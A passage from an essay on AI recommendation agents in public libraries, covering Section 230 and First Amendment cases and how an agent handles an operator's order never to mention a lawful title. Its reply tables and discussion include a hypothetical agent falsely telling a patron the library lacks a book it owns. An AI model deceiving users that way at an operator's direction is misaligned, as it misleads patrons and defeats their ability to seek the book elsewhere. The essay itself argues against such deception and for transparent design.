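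The judges added that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching, because TikTok would then have looked more like a store of other people's videos than a promoter of one. Their distinction matches the one between answering a title search and making an unrequested suggestion, but they drew it to decide whether TikTok was immune, not what a service ought to show.

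Other courts have disagreed with *Anderson*, including in two cases about racist killings. The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine Black worshippers murdered in a Charleston church in 2015, sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's recommendations had helped radicalize the killer. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims because arranging other people's content is part of publishing it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

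In July 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed claims against several platforms over the murder of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority held that Section 230 protected the platforms if the recommendations were other people's content, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own speech. Two of the five judges dissented. By contrast, the court in *Anderson* accepted that recommendations are the platform's own speech but did not treat that as a complete defense.

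Courts have not settled when algorithmic recommendations count as speech under *Moody v. NetChoice*. In a September 2025 case about a California law restricting personalized feeds for children, the Ninth Circuit held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. An operator therefore can't assume that everything its recommender does counts as speech.

These cases pose little immediate danger to a library that suggests a hateful novel. Losing immunity doesn't make a service liable, because a claimant still has to prove a legal wrong such as negligence. American courts have rarely held publishers responsible for what readers do after reading a lawful book. A well-known exception involved *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. Unlike *The Last Clean Valley*, it contained instructions, and its publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had meant to help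 murderers.

The agent's own words may carry more risk. Section 230 protects a service for content that someone else provides, and a description written by a model does not fit easily into that category. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during oral argument in 2023. A false statement that an author promotes hatred could also lead to a defamation claim. OpenAI won an early defamation case over ChatGPT's output in Georgia in May 2025, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable user would not have taken the claim as fact. A library could not make that argument about a note its staff had signed after reading the whole book, so the note needs to be accurate.

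### Why a public library differs from a shop

The same instruction to an agent can be lawful for a bookshop and unlawful for a public library. The table shows the general rules in the United States.

| | Public library | Private bookshop or streaming service |
|---|---|---|
| Does the First Amendment limit what it withholds? | Yes in principle, though not where *Llano* applies | No |
| Does it have free-speech rights of its own? | Generally none against its own state | Yes, including for editorial choices under *Moody* |
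| Can the public obtain its rules? | Often, through public records laws | Usually only if the company publishes them or a court orders it to |

A private shop can refuse to stock or recommend almost any book, and can choose its titles to suit a religion or a political cause. Officials may criticize those choices but may not coerce the shop into suppressing a book. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York regulator was accused of pressing insurers to drop a gun-rights group.

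A public library is part of the government, so its decisions about ideas raise constitutional questions that a shop's do not. The closest Supreme Court precedent on software is *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). The Court upheld a law that required libraries receiving certain federal funds to install internet filters against obscene images and images harmful to minors. No opinion had a majority, but several justices relied on the fact that an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. Justice Anthony Kennedy said that an adult who could not easily get the filter removed might have grounds for a legal challenge.

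That decision was about pornography, not hateful books, but it gives libraries outside *Llano*'s reach good reason to let adults bypass any filter just by asking. An agent that falsely said the library didn't have a book would defeat that safeguard, because patrons don't ask staff to unblock a book they think the library doesn't own.

A vendor such as OverDrive is a private company that can decide what to offer libraries, but it also runs part of a public service. If the library writes the AI system's instructions, the library is responsible for them. If the vendor writes them without telling the library, patrons may have no constitutional claim against the vendor, and the library's board can't debate them. The contract should therefore require the vendor to disclose every instruction and filter that affects what patrons can find.

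There are also non-legal reasons to hold a library to a stricter standard. It spends public money, serves people with widely differing views, and is often the only free source of books nearby. A shop that sells only feminist fiction can say so and let customers go elsewhere. Neither has a right to mislead people about what it offers.

### When the operator forbids a title

Suppose the library's director, tired of complaints about *The Last Clean Valley*, adds the instruction "Never mention this title," but the novel stays in the catalog. A patron then asks whether the library has *The Last Clean Valley*.

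The agent could give several replies, and they differ in honesty as well as in obedience.

| Reply | Follows the instruction? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, and you can borrow it now." | No | Yes |
| "I can't help with that title in this chat. The catalog search or a librarian can tell you whether we have it." | In substance | Yes |
| "Here are some other thrillers you might like." | Yes | Doubtful, since it avoids the question |
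| "No, we don't have that book." | Yes | No |

OpenAI's 2025 rules favor the second reply. The operator outranks the patron, so the agent should follow the restriction. But by default the model must not mislead people by lying or by withholding something that would materially change their understanding. An operator can override this default only explicitly, and "never mention this title" is not an explicit instruction to lie. In a similar example, an operator requires answers in metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. OpenAI would consider it misleading to give the kilometers without comment.

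The result could change if the director wrote, "Tell patrons we don't own it." In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a bot to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply follows that instruction. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it leaves enforcement against the operator to itself and does not ask the model to refuse. On that reasoning, an agent might tell a patron that the library doesn't own a book when it does.

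Claude's constitution is stricter here. An operator can stop Claude from discussing the novel but can't make it lie to a patron about the collection. Claude would also tell the patron that it can't help with the title, so he could ask someone else. This is the better rule for a library because the director loses only the ability to deceive patrons, which no legitimate purpose of a catalog requires.

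Sending the patron to the catalog search solves his problem without requiring the agent to judge the director's reasons for the instruction. Some people would go further and have the agent say yes, because the instruction is a bad one, the question is a factual one about a public collection, and *The Last Clean Valley* is a lawful book. But the agent doesn't know why the director wrote the instruction. The library might have just withdrawn the novel because of a court order, or be correcting a license that never covered e-books. If agents disclosed whatever they thought operators should not restrict, they would also disobey instructions given for good reasons.

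The reply does reveal that the title is restricted, which a director who wants secrecy will dislike. OpenAI allows an operator to mark an instruction as confidential, in which case the model should decline without confirming that the instruction exists. It can do this without lying. But a public library has little excuse for such secrecy. ALA says that patrons have a right to know why an automated system made a decision that affected them, and a secret list of unmentionable books is hard to reconcile with that right.

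The same instruction is harder to notice if the graduate student asks for novels that encourage contempt. He hasn't named the book, so an agent that leaves it out hasn't avoided a question. A list of five novels would not mislead him if the agent presented them as examples. If he asked for every such novel in the library, the agent should tell him that its list leaves some titles out and direct him to the subject search.

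OpenAI's 2025 rules call for more openness when the law requires an omission. If local law forces a model to leave out something OpenAI would allow, the model must tell the user in each response what kind of information is missing and why. A vendor that removed Holocaust denial from its agent's answers in Germany would have to say so. Patrons have as much reason to want that notice when a director restricts content out of irritation as when criminal law requires the restriction.

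The library can avoid most of this conflict through design. When a patron types a title, the app can look it up in the catalog with ordinary software and show the result beside the chat, regardless of the language model's reply. Instructions to the model then couldn't hide the book. If the director still wanted to keep *The Last Clean Valley* from patrons, the library would have to remove it from the collection under its written policy, in a decision that people could see and challenge.
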